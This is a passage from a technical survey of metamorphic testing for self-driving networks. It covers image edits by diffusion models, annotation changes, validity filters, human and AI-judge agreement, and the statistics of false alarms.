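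AutoMT then edits an image. FLUX.1-Fill adds objects inside a marked area, and InstructPix2Pix changes the whole scene, for example by adding rain. Both are diffusion models, a type of image generator covered in a later section. VISTA, a model trained on driving videos, turns the edited image into a one-second clip.

### How many follow-ups were valid

Liang and colleagues applied AutoMT to 217 source cases from A2D2 and 167 from the Udacity recordings. They counted a follow-up as valid if the type of road had not changed, the parts of the relation were consistent with each other, and the intended alteration was visible. Language and vision-language models carried out these checks. The researchers compared AutoMT with nine relations taken from earlier work and with two simpler uses of ChatGPT-4o:

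| Method | Valid in Germany | Valid in California |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 40.7% | 47.9% |
| Nine relations written by people | 50.4% | 38.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o without traffic rules | 36.1% | 32.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o with traffic rules but no fixed vocabulary | 31.5% | 19.6% |

More than half of AutoMT's follow-ups were invalid, mostly because the alteration did not show up properly in the picture. On average, AutoMT was about as reliable as the human-written relations, but it produced 46 different alterations instead of 9, including dust storms and a collision on the road ahead.

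Liang and colleagues tested six networks and found more violations with AutoMT than with any other method, for every network in both regions. AutoMT's violation rates ranged from 9.1% to 27.8%. The abstract's figure of up to 20.55% more violations is the difference in percentage points between AutoMT and the weakest alternative for ResNet101 in Germany (25.71% against 5.16%). AutoMT's lead over the best alternative was between 0.27 and 14.28 points.

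AutoMT may owe some of this lead to its number of valid follow-ups. In a later study that used only valid pairs, it flagged 44.1% of them, far above the violation rates for any network. Those rates therefore probably include invalid follow-ups in the total. If so, a method that produces more valid follow-ups will report more violations. That could explain much of AutoMT's lead over human-written relations in California, but not in Germany, where the human-written relations had more valid follow-ups.

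The tolerance is also hard to interpret, because Liang and colleagues derived it from the variation in predictions across all six networks. More variation makes it harder to pass a rule that requires a slowdown and easier to pass one that requires no change. Replacing one network could therefore change the results for the other five.

The generated video may also cause false alarms. VISTA uses the source car's speed to create the clip, so the scene moves past as fast as before. Two of the networks process several frames and could estimate the car's speed from this movement. If they output the old speed, that would be consistent with the video, but AutoMT would count it as a failure to slow down.

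### How often drivers agreed with AutoMT

Fifteen licensed drivers rated 118 valid pairs. They scored realism at 3.61 out of 5 on average and then judged whether the network's speed or steering was reasonable after the alteration.

| | Drivers: unreasonable | Drivers: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMT: violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| AutoMT: no violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

By this measure, a third of AutoMT's alarms were false (14.8% of all pairs, out of the 44.1% it flagged). It also missed 39% of the outputs that drivers considered unreasonable (19.0% of all pairs, out of 48.3%). AutoMT and the drivers' majority agreed on 66.2% of pairs, compared with about 50% if AutoMT had issued the same number of alarms at random. The majority view is an uncertain standard because the drivers scored only 0.25 for agreement with each other on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect.

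In one false alarm, AutoMT added snow and the network kept its speed, which the drivers considered safe in that scene. In one of the misses, AutoMT added a red light and the network slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected the car to stop. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the networks, which rarely output a speed of zero because of biases in their training data. The relation was also too weak. The traffic rule requires cars to stop at a red light, but AutoMT can express only four responses: slow down, turn left, turn right and keep current. A car that slows down but still drives through the light therefore passes the test.

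## Objects added to a scene with their annotations: semantic image fuzzing and TigAug

A traffic rule rarely gives the exact speed a car should choose after a tester adds a pedestrian. Exact answers are easier to get for perception, the part of a driving system that finds and names the things in a picture. It outputs either a set of boxes, each with a class such as "car", or a class for every pixel. Many datasets include the correct outputs, called annotations. When a program pastes a car into an image, it can also update the annotation, because the pixels the car covers are known.

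Write g for the perception system and τ′ for the change to the annotation that matches the image change τ. The relation is

g(τ(i)) = τ′(g(i))

For light rain, τ′ changes nothing, so this is an ordinary invariance relation. For a mirrored image W pixels wide, τ′ turns a box that runs from x₁ to x₂ into one that runs from W − x₂ to W − x₁. For an added car, τ′ adds a box. As with steering labels, the recorded annotation can replace the system's output g(i). Either way, the test assumes that τ′ correctly describes the change to the scene.

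That assumption can fail even for simple geometry. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, rotated photographs by up to 90° and rotated the boxes to match. They compared boxes by their overlap, also known as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

The boxes have to stay upright. If the software rotates a box's four corners and draws a new upright box around them, a 45° turn gives a round sign 100 pixels across an expected box 141 pixels wide. A perfect detection is still 100 pixels wide, so its overlap with the expected box is only 10,000/20,000, or 0.5. Spieker and Gotlieb scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of real objects found with the share of detections that are correct, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A perfect detection would pass the lowest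 threshold at best. They counted a drop in mAP of more than 0.05 as a failure.

### What should happen to the objects already there

*Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2020) presented MetaOD, which cuts objects out of some images and inserts them into others. MetaOD ignores what the detector reports for the inserted object and requires its other results to stay the same. The test needs no annotations, but a detector that misses an inserted pedestrian passes as long as it still finds the other objects. If applied strictly, the test also fails a detector that finds a real car it had missed in the original image.

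In *MultiTest*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) expect the system to detect the new object as well as everything it detected before, so missing the new object is a failure. They objected that MetaOD could leave a car hanging in the air. Their tool renders 3D car models into camera images and laser scans, places them only on the road surface, and rejects positions where they would collide with something.

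### Semantic image fuzzing

Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, applied it to systems that assign a class to every pixel. Their source was Cityscapes, a collection of street images that people had labelled by hand, at an average cost of more than 90 minutes per image. Their program adds a car or a person to such an image, labels included, in about 0.6 seconds:

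1. It lists all the cars and people in the labelled images, along with their outlines.
2. It picks one at random that nothing else hides. A car must measure at least 100 pixels on its longest side and a person at least 50.
3. It checks that the two images have their vanishing points (where the edges of a straight road seem to meet) in the same quarter of the picture, that the object's lower left corner would be on the road, and that its median brightness is within about 2% of the area it would cover.
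4. It copies the object to the same pixel position it had in its own image and changes the labels of the covered pixels to "car" or "person".

The program can also recolour a car, which leaves the labels unchanged. It shifts the hue of the whole vehicle, so red brake lights may turn blue.

Copying an object to the same position keeps its size right only if the horizon is at the same height in both images, and a quarter of the picture is a coarse check. This can cause the same kind of scale error as with RMT's approaching pedestrian. For example, a car whose wheels are 100 pixels below the horizon in the original image but only 80 pixels below it in the new one looks 25% too large.

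Pixel labels stay correct when a new object partly hides an old one, because the covered pixels get the new class and the rest keep their old one. But the program always draws the new object on top, and in one example it put a car over a person walking a dog. It also doesn't add shadows, and it can put a car with bright sunlit reflections in a cloudy street. The edited labels still match the picture in these cases, so impossible scenes can't be detected from the annotations.

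### Failures and false alarms in semantic image fuzzing

Woodlief and colleagues tested the five best systems on the Cityscapes leaderboard that had public code and trained weights. They first removed 42 of the 3,475 images because the top system labelled less than 95% of their pixels correctly. They then ran each system on 150,000 altered images, 50,000 for each kind of change. They counted a test as a failure if the share of correctly labelled pixels was at least 1 percentage point lower in the altered image than in the source image.

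The 750,000 runs produced 1,210 failures (0.16%), on 884 altered images. Added cars caused 877 of the failures, added people 280 and new colours 53. EfficientPS, which ranked second of the five, had the most failures, with 477.

The low failure rate partly reflects the threshold. Cityscapes images measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so 1 percentage point is about 21,000 pixels. A person 50 pixels tall covers at most 2,500 pixels, or 0.12% of the image. A system could miss that person, or a car that fits in a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and still pass. The test therefore mostly detects large mislabelled areas, often on objects already in the scene. When the program added a person in front of a bus, EfficientPS labelled the bus as a train. When it added a car in front of a truck, EfficientPS labelled part of the truck as a building, and its score fell by 23.3 points. Scoring the inserted object's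 pixels separately would catch missed pedestrians.

The three researchers inspected every failure with a drop of 5 points or more and a tenth of the smaller ones. If any of them considered an image unrealistic, they recorded a false alarm:

| System | False alarms, drop of 1 to 5 points | Drop of 5 to 10 points | Drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
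| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | no failures |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | no failures |

Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers look at the largest drops first. But for four of the five systems, false alarms were more common among drops of 5 to 10 points than among smaller ones. This pattern is uncertain because there were few large drops (only 20 failures reached the highest category), though a badly placed car could plausibly confuse a system over a wide area and so cause a large drop.

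The researchers also tried to filter out bad images automatically by training a classifier on more than 48,000 images, about half of them altered. It learned to tell altered images from originals but not realistic alterations from unrealistic ones. Nobody had labeled which altered images were realistic, because checking 24,000 by hand would have been impractical.

### TigAug: traffic lights that change with their annotations

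Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, test traffic light detectors with both kinds of relation. Each annotation consists of a box and a state, such as "stop" or "go left". Seven of their twelve alterations keep the annotation and five rewrite it:

| Alteration | Change to the annotation |
|---|---|
| Rain, snow, fog, lens flare | None |
| Overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | None |
| Swap red and green | Change the state, keep the box |
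| Move a light sideways | Shift the box by its own width |
| Add copies of lights | Add a box and state for each copy |
| Turn a light by 90° | Swap the box's width and height, and change the state of an arrow |
| Shrink the scene, as if from farther away | Shrink and move every box |

The colour swap changes all the red and green lights in an image together, so that two lights for the same direction still match. The software then turns each light upside down to keep red at the top. Arrows need a separate rule because rotation changes their direction. For example, a left arrow on a horizontal light points straight ahead after a clockwise quarter turn, so its state changes from "go left" to "go straight".

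Rewriting a box is easy to get wrong. To shrink the scene, the software adds a border, fills it with invented scenery and scales the picture back to its original size. If the border adds 320 pixels to the width of a 1,280-pixel image, a light centred 1,000 pixels from the left edge moves to 928. The formula printed in the paper shrinks the box but doesn't move its centre, so the expected box for a light 20 pixels wide would miss the light entirely. The software probably does this correctly, because the detectors' scores fell by only 17.1% for this alteration, the smallest drop of the twelve. A sudden collapse in every detector's score would be a reason to draw the expected boxes on a few images and check them.

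Lu and colleagues trained four detectors on each of two datasets, LISA and Bosch. They report changes in mAP, not numbers of errors:

| Detector | LISA, source | LISA, altered | Bosch, source | Bosch, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.422 | 0.283 | 0.163 |
| YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.426 | 0.220 | 0.156 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.212 | 0.155 | 0.081 |
| SSD | 0.315 | 0.168 | 0.057 | 0.037 |

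The average drop is 39.8%, with equal weight given to all eight detectors, including the SSD version trained on Bosch, which was hardly usable on unaltered images. Rotated lights caused the largest drop, 63.9%, probably because the detectors had seen few horizontal lights in training. Motion blur lowered scores by 63.5% and fog by 50.3%.

### Lights that nobody could see

Some of these drops came from images in which the annotation was no longer correct. Lu and colleagues asked graduate students to judge whether the altered LISA images looked natural. Two students practised on a sample of 6,000 images, settling disagreements with a third, until their Cohen's kappa reached 0.845, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then judged the rest, and the whole job took two person-months. On average, they judged 27.9% of the images for each alteration unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain, exposure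 changes, motion blur and shrinking, and between 32% and 56% for the other seven alterations.

In most of the unnatural snow and fog images, the traffic lights were invisible even to people. The annotations still contained their boxes, so a detector that correctly reported nothing was penalized. If fog hid 40% of the lights, a perfect detector could find only the other 60%, so its average precision could not exceed 0.6. Invalid images alone would account for that 40% drop.

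Lu and colleagues conclude that testers can use the images without removing the unnatural ones. They base this on retraining, where YOLOv5 and YOLOX did about equally well on natural images whether or not the added training data included unnatural ones. But their results suggest that removing unnatural images does matter for testing, because the original detectors' scores fell by less without them.

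### The overlap score of a partly hidden car

An inserted object can hide an old one in the same way as fog. For example, a parked car might have a box 200 pixels wide and 100 high. A tester then pastes a van over its right-hand side, leaving only the left 80 pixels visible. The visible part has an area of 8,000 square pixels and the old box 20,000, so their overlap is 8,000/20,000 = 0.4. At the common threshold of 0.5, the verdict depends on which box the tester expects:

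| The detector draws a box around | Expected: old box | Expected: visible part |
|---|---|---|
| The visible part | 0.4, fail | 1.0, pass |
| The whole car, including the hidden part | 1.0, pass | 0.4, fail |

Gao and colleagues leave an old object's box unchanged unless the new object hides more than 90% of the old one. They then mark the old object "DontCare" and leave it out of the score, which prevents false alarms for cars that have practically vanished. But when something covers a car from one side, a detector that outlines only the visible part would fail whenever between 50% and 90% of the car is hidden, because the overlap between its box and the old one equals the visible share of the old box. The method for making training images in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) removes fully hidden objects from the annotation and updates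 the outlines and boxes of partly hidden ones.

When an added object partly hides a car, testers should follow the annotation convention of the detector's training data. If the original annotators drew boxes around whole cars and guessed the hidden parts, the old box is still correct. Otherwise, the box has to shrink if the new object hides one end of the car. A pedestrian in front of the middle of the car leaves both ends visible, so the box stays the same under either convention.

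The averaged mAP score is stricter than a single threshold of 0.5. If the van hid only 40% of the car, a box around the visible part would have an overlap of 0.6 with the old box. That overlap would pass at 0.5 but exceed only the two lowest of the ten thresholds that Lu and colleagues use.

When a generative model draws the new object, the tester may not know its exact outline. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) describes a system that plans a position, has an image-editing model draw the object there, and then uses a vision-language model to find what was drawn and refit the boxes. Refitting corrects the box when a car comes out smaller than planned, but any error in the refitted box becomes an error in the expected answer. Annotations for the other objects may need less correction. In *MObI* (2025), a detector's boxes for untouched objects stayed almost identical after a diffusion model redrew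 another object.

### Why a correct box does not give the correct steering

Detecting an object and reacting to it are separate abilities. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into recorded scenes, at the point the recording car's front bumper reached 0.5 to 2 seconds later. They rendered each object into every camera view and earlier frame the models used. They used estimated depth and laser measurements to hide any part of the object that was behind something else. A manual check of 100 views found no errors in which parts were hidden, and a standard detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects.

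Six driving models that output paths nevertheless reacted weakly. Even in the most favourable case, with a pedestrian standing 2 seconds ahead, 62% of the paths from Alpamayo 1.5 were unsafe. This model writes out its reasoning before it outputs a path. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, this reasoning usually mentioned the person and the need to slow or stop, but in most cases the path did not slow enough to avoid a collision. Testing only the perception of these models would have missed this failure. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) also found that evidence of a hazard was present inside Alpamayo 1.5 but had little effect on its braking.

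The correct box also leaves the correct response open. To retrain one of the models, Theodoridis and colleagues had to construct expected paths for the altered scenes. For an object in the car's way, they kept the original route and calculated the constant braking needed to stop 1 metre short of it:

a = min(v² / (2s), 8 m/s²)

Here v is the car's speed, s is the distance to the stopping point, and 8 m/s² is roughly the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. With 9 metres to stop, a car at 30 km/h has to brake at 3.9 m/s² and a car at 15 km/h at only 1 m/s², although the picture and the box are the same. Steering around the object might also be safe, but the formula does not include that option.

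When the researchers placed the same objects off the car's path, they kept the recorded path as the correct answer. But RMT's rule requires the car to slow down for a pedestrian at the roadside. Both expectations are defensible. Which one is right depends on how close the person is to the road and whether they seem about to cross, and the box isn't enough to determine either of these.

For an inserted car, the correct response also depends on how fast that car is moving. A car ahead travelling as fast as the test vehicle may require no reaction, while a stationary one in the same place requires braking or a swerve. Even with several frames, Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted stationary car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and its successor, Alpamayo 2, in 24%. A single altered image, such as one from semantic image fuzzing, does not determine the pasted car's speed. Even if the car's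 pixel labels are exactly right, the tester has to decide how fast it is moving before any steering angle or speed for the test vehicle can count as correct.

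## Scenes edited by diffusion models: DILLEMA and later tools

Semantic image fuzzing copies pixels from one photograph to another, so the program can record exactly which pixels changed. A diffusion model instead generates new pixels from a text description. It can turn a cloudy street into a snowy one without the sets of sunny and snowy images that DeepRoad needed, but it can also make unintended changes, such as altering the road layout.

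### How a diffusion model edits a road image

During training, a diffusion model receives images with added random noise and learns to estimate that noise. To edit a photograph, the software compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers, z₀, and adds noise to it. This is the usual rule, which *HG-Lane* (2026) applies to images of road lanes:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. The model then removes the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

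The amount of noise determines how much of the original survives. If ᾱₜ is 0.75, the original has a weight of 0.87 and the noise 0.5, so the broad layout of the road remains. If ᾱₜ is 0.04, the weights are 0.2 and 0.98, and the model has to invent most of the scene. Testers usually choose the amount through a setting called strength, which runs from 0 to 1. Low strength keeps the road in place but may be too weak to cover it with snow. At high strength, the layout needs some other control:

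| Control | What it holds in place | Whether it protects the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | The kinds of things in the scene | No, because "a road with two cars" fits a bend in either direction |
| Mask | Everything outside the area to be edited | Only if the lane is outside that area |
| Segmentation map | The outline of each class, such as road or car | The road's edges, but lane lines only if they have their own class |
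| Depth map | The distance to each surface | Not the painted lines, which are as flat as the road |
| Edge map | Sharp boundaries, including painted lines | Yes, if the lines appear in the map |

A mask suits added objects, and AutoMT uses one with FLUX.1-Fill. A change of weather affects the whole picture, so it needs one of the maps. Canny edges are lines that a standard algorithm draws wherever brightness changes sharply. *AtteConDA* (2026) uses them because thin structures such as lane boundaries and poles matter in driving images. *HG-Lane* also uses them, so that the old lane annotations still fit the new image.

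An add-on network called ControlNet feeds the edge map into the diffusion model. The map influences the picture but does not guarantee that every line stays where it was. Worn lane markings may also be too faint to appear in the map. Shadow edges do appear, and the diffusion model could draw them as lane lines.

### DILLEMA's five steps

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, present a scene mutator that turns a picture into text, edits the text and paints a new picture from it:

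1. A captioning model, BLIP2, describes the image, for example as a road with two cars in cloudy weather.
2. A language model, LLaMA-2, picks out the parts of the caption that could change without affecting the correct answer. For road scenes these might be the weather, the light or a car's colour, but not the cars themselves.
3. LLaMA-2 suggests alternatives, such as snow instead of clouds.
4. It rewrites the whole caption, which helps to avoid contradictions such as a snow-covered desert.
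5. A diffusion model with ControlNet paints a new image from the new caption and an edge map of the original.

In step 2, DILLEMA uses only the caption to decide which alterations are label-preserving. If the caption leaves out a pedestrian at the kerb, the new caption probably will too. A few lines in the edge map are then the only input that can keep the pedestrian in the edited image.

For driving, Baresi and colleagues tested a network that assigns a class to every pixel, not one that steers. They made 10,000 images from SHIFT, a dataset of simulated drives, and kept the original pixel labels. The share of pixels that the network labelled correctly fell from 99% to 90% for roads, from 97% to 87% for vehicles and from 97% to 38% for pavements. Some of the pavement errors may come from wrong labels, because an edge map shows where the kerb is but not whether the ground beyond it is pavement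 or grass.

### The human check

Baresi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether roads, vehicles and pedestrians had survived in 100 randomly chosen driving images. Five people answered each question, and the researchers discarded it unless at least four agreed. The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages:

| Element | Questions | Discarded | Preserved |
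|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 100 | 7 | 98.9% (92 of 93) |
| Vehicles | 25 | 1 | 100% (24 of 24) |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 2 | 84.6% (11 of 13) |

With only 13 usable answers, the true rate for pedestrians could be from about 55% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval). Discarding questions also makes the results look better, since people may disagree because an object has become hard to recognise. If every discarded question counted as a loss, the rates would be 92% for roads, 96% for vehicles and 73% for pedestrians.

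The figure for roads is also weaker evidence than it seems that the correct steering stayed the same. An edited image can still show a road even if the road now bends the other way, and Baresi and colleagues do not report asking whether the lane had kept its shape.

They ran a similar check on edited photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday images, and two of the results are hard to reconcile. In a random sample of 300, only one image had lost its original label. But among 100 images that the network ResNet18 had misclassified, people considered only 82.7% valid. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of all the edited images, so if 17.3% of the misclassified images were invalid, at least 9% of all the edited images were invalid. The random sample should have contained about 28 of them instead of one. The researchers used two types of question, which may explain the difference.

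They checked only a random sample of the driving images, not the ones the network failed on. Invalid images are probably more common among the failures, so the high rates in the table are weak evidence of how many failures were real.

### Why a lost pedestrian matters more than a changed sky

If a diffusion model repaints a blue sky grey, the correct steering and speed normally stay the same. But if it erases a pedestrian in front of the car, the correct response changes from braking to driving on. An invariance test, which requires the same output for both images, would then fail a network that correctly stops braking and pass one that never reacts to pedestrians.

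In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this difference deliberately. They removed pedestrians from real camera images with LaMa, an image-filling tool that is not a diffusion model, and separately darkened the same images to look like night. They treated the darkening as irrelevant to the correct path, although under RMT's rule the car should drive more slowly. Removing a pedestrian could change the correct path only if the path planned without that person came within a metre of where they had been.

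The researchers also checked their edits with a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the darkened ones. Testers could use such a detector to reject diffusion images that have lost a pedestrian, but the result for darkened images suggests it would also reject about a tenth of valid night scenes.

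When an edit removes a pedestrian, the pixel labels also become wrong. In DILLEMA's tests, the share of misclassified pedestrian pixels rose by 34 percentage points. If 15% of the pedestrians had vanished, even a perfect network would be marked wrong on about 15% of those pixels, so missing people might explain nearly half of the increase. This estimate is rough because it is based on the same 13 answers. Retraining raised the network's accuracy on pedestrians from 38% to 62%, but any images with vanished pedestrians would also have trained it to mark people who weren't there.

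### Three image scores and a lane that bends the other way

Checking every image by hand is slow, so some tools filter them with automatic scores. Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2023), in *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI*, present GenFuzzer, which masks the main object in a photograph and has a diffusion model paint a different one there, such as a panda instead of a dog. They tried three scores:

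- **CLIP** converts the image and the text prompt into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It tests whether the picture fits the description.
- **SSIM** compares the edited image with its source in brightness, contrast and structure. Software usually calculates it in small windows and averages the results.
- **FID** compares two sets of images. A recognition network extracts features from every image, and the score measures how far apart the two sets are in the averages (μ) and covariances (Σ) of those features:

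FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since FID is defined for sets, it isn't clear how Missaoui and colleagues used it to accept or reject single images. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, they required at least 0.8 for CLIP, at least 0.6 for SSIM and at most 0.2 for FID. The filters accepted very different shares of the same images:

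| Source images | CLIP | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58.0% | 49.4% | 92.0% |
| Leaves | 97.8% | 58.5% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (very small photographs) | 12.6% | 28.9% | 8.1% |

For CLIP on CIFAR-10, the paper prints 20.56%, but its count of 226 out of 1,800 images gives 12.6%.

GenFuzzer's experiments did not include roads, and none of the three scores measures which way a road bends. Suppose an image shows a road curving left with a radius of 100 metres. A tester asks for "a country road on a cloudy day", and the model makes the sky grey but also makes the road curve right. For a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase, the correct front-wheel angle changes from 1.6° left to 1.6° right, a difference of about 48° at the steering wheel.

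The edited image can still pass all three filters:

- The prompt fits a left-hand bend and a right-hand bend equally well, so the CLIP score hardly changes.
- If the dataset has as many left-hand bends as right-hand ones and the model reverses them all, the averages and covariances also stay about the same. FID therefore remains low, much as mirrored roads could satisfy DeepRoad's discriminators.
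- With a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road and a focal length of 600 pixels, all the road more than 10 metres ahead fits into the 90 rows below the horizon. That is 19% of the picture. Even if SSIM were 0 throughout this strip and 0.9 elsewhere, the average would be 0.73, well above the threshold of 0.6.

The SSIM filter can also make the opposite mistake. Heavy snow changes the brightness and texture of the whole picture, so the filter might reject a snowy image even if the road is in the right place.

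*DriveCtrl* (2026) likewise criticises FID for ignoring whether a scene makes sense. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) includes a more useful score, which compares a segmentation network's output on the generated image with the source image's pixel labels. This score could reveal the reversed bend if the tester scores the road separately, so that sky and buildings don't dominate the average.

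### Narrowing the lane while expecting the same steering

Even when an edit is perfect, the test can expect the wrong steering. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* uses Stable Diffusion XL to change the background slightly, add snow or narrow the lane. Its tests require the steering to stay the same, within a tolerance, in all three cases.

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving 0.5 metres to the right of the centre of a 3.5-metre lane. It has 35 centimetres to spare on the right, so the driver may reasonably keep going straight. If the edit narrows the lane to 2.8 metres by moving both lines inwards equally, the car's right side is exactly above the line and the driver has to steer left. With a look-ahead distance of 20 metres, returning to the centre requires turning the front wheels about 0.4°, or the steering wheel about 6°.

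A car in the middle of the lane may need to steer too. If the model moves only the left line inwards by 0.7 metres, the centre of the lane shifts 0.35 metres to the right, and the car has to turn its front wheels by about 0.3°. The relation is therefore most reliable on a straight road with the car in the middle and both lines moving equally. A request for a narrower lane doesn't specify which line should move, so the tester has to measure how far each line moved in the edited image.

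The researchers tested a DAVE-2 network on recorded simulator drives that included crashes, and counted an alarm as correct if it predicted a crash:

| Alteration | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different background | 137 | 77 | 59 |
| Snow | 141 | 72 | 55 |
| Narrower lane | 135 | 87 | 61 |

Narrowing the lane produced the most false alarms, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The table also can't show whether the correct steering stayed the same after the lane was narrowed, because the crashes happened on the original road.

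The three alterations may have given similar results because the edits were similar. The researchers set the strength to 0.2 and mention no edge or depth map. In common software, this strength runs only the last fifth of the noise-removal steps, which protects the road's shape but may leave the lane almost as wide as before.

### HorizonWeaver's filters

In *HorizonWeaver*, Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor for driving scenes. Much of the training data came from another editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, so they checked its edits for mistakes automatically. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, checked whether altered pedestrians looked real, whether vehicles faced the right way and whether removed objects had gone. For removals and traffic lights, they also compared edge maps of the area before and after the edit using SSIM, a measure of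 structural similarity. Only 56% of all the edited images passed.

Comparing edges makes the check less sensitive to colour and light, and cropping to the edited area helps it detect local damage. An edge map of a whole road scene can be mostly black, and black areas match perfectly, so a reversed bend might barely lower the average.

For changes of weather, season or time of day, however, Soroco and colleagues describe only one check, in which the vision-language model judges whether the two images show the same scene. These edits repaint the entire road, so they need an edge check along the lane lines at least as much as edits to a traffic light need an edge check.

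The researchers also estimated distances in images edited by HorizonWeaver and compared them with laser measurements. HorizonWeaver scored 67.7 and Qwen-Image-Edit scored 58.8. A score of 100 normally means that every estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the measured distance. Some of the error may come from the distance estimates rather than the edits. The test also cannot detect lane lines moved across a flat road.

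In a separate study, 26 people chose HorizonWeaver's image over those of four other editors 61.1% of the time, but Soroco and colleagues do not report how often the filter's results matched people's judgments.

### Whether the rest of the scene stays unchanged

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficImag*, relied on human raters to test commercial image editors. Their pictures came from fixed roadside cameras, not from cars. Each editor received 30 requests to remove a road user and 30 to insert one, and carried out each request twice:

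| Editor | Failed removals | Failed insertions | Insertions with the wrong position, size or direction | LPIPS outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0.052 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 15.0% | 28.3% | 21.7% | 0.061 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 18.3% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 0.068 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 35.0% | 0.081 |

Even the best editor failed on 10% of removals and 23% of insertions. *Text2Traffic* (2025) found similar problems in images from vehicle cameras, where general-purpose editors often drew objects at the wrong scale or misaligned with the scene.

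LPIPS compares two images using features that a recognition network extracts, and a score of 0 means no difference. Li and colleagues measured it outside the edited area and concluded from the low scores that most errors were local. But an average over a large area can hide a small loss. A distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels covers only 0.05% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, so removing that person could barely change the score.

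Li and colleagues also had three video generators continue edited scenes for eight seconds. Three people, who did not know which generator had made each video, checked whether the background and the other road users stayed consistent. Both did in 81.7% of videos from Seedance 2.0, 73.3% from Sora 2 Pro and 63.3% from Veo 3.1. Single images probably fail less often than these videos, which failed 18% to 37% of the time, because a video has many more frames in which something can go wrong.

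### How far AI judges agree with people

A vision-language model can replace human raters only if it agrees with them. In *VETO* (2026), a study of ways to protect photographs from AI editing, five people judged whether 300 edits had succeeded. Google's Gemini agreed with the majority on 87.0% of the edits, and Qwen agreed on 71.9% of those it could score. Pairs of human raters agreed 82.1% of the time on average. Gemini was therefore about as reliable as a human rater, at least at judging whether an edit had succeeded overall.

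Testers also need to know whether the rest of the image has stayed the same, and the evidence on this point is weaker. For 100 edits in *ImageEdit-R1* (2026), AI scores correlated with human scores at 0.66 for following the instruction and 0.59 for preserving the rest of the image. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a vision-language model was too lenient about visual flaws, including misaligned layouts.

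AI judges' ratings of driving scenes also differ. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) used three judges to estimate how often vehicles left the road in scenes made with NVIDIA's Cosmos. The estimates were 1.26% from Claude, 3.95% from GPT-4o and 5.49% from Gemini. All three judges ranked the editing tools in the same order on this measure, so they may be more useful for comparing tools than for deciding whether a particular image is valid.

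Irrelevant information can also influence an AI judge's verdict. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), researchers gave five AI judges a made-up majority vote for the image that people had rejected, and all five then agreed less with the human choice. A tester should therefore not tell the judge how the driving network responded to an image.

Even a fairly accurate judge leaves many false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose the road has moved in 50 of 1,000 edited images, and a driving network fails on all 50 and on 1% of the 950 valid ones. Without a judge to filter the images, 84% of the reported failures are false alarms. A judge that is right 87% of the time on both kinds of image would remove most of the invalid ones, but about 44% of the remaining failures would be false alarms.

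## Generated scenery inside a driving simulator

After repainting a stored photograph, a tester has to decide how the car should steer in the new picture. Letting the network drive a simulated car avoids this decision. The oracle for such a closed-loop test counts lane departures, collisions and traffic violations, which the simulator can detect because it stores the position of every object. A generative model can still supply new scenery by repainting each camera image before the network receives it. But the simulator detects failures using its own road layout, so the test is fair only if the repainted image shows the same road.

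### Judging the drive instead of the angle

Write xₜ for the state of the simulated world at step t, including the car's position, and i(xₜ) for the camera image from that position. The driving network f turns the image into steering, and the simulator's physics P calculates the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ, f(i(xₜ)))

A model passes a lane-keeping test if |d(xₜ)| ≤ D at every step, where d is the car's distance from the centre of the lane and D is the largest distance allowed. The test does not use the correct steering angle f*.

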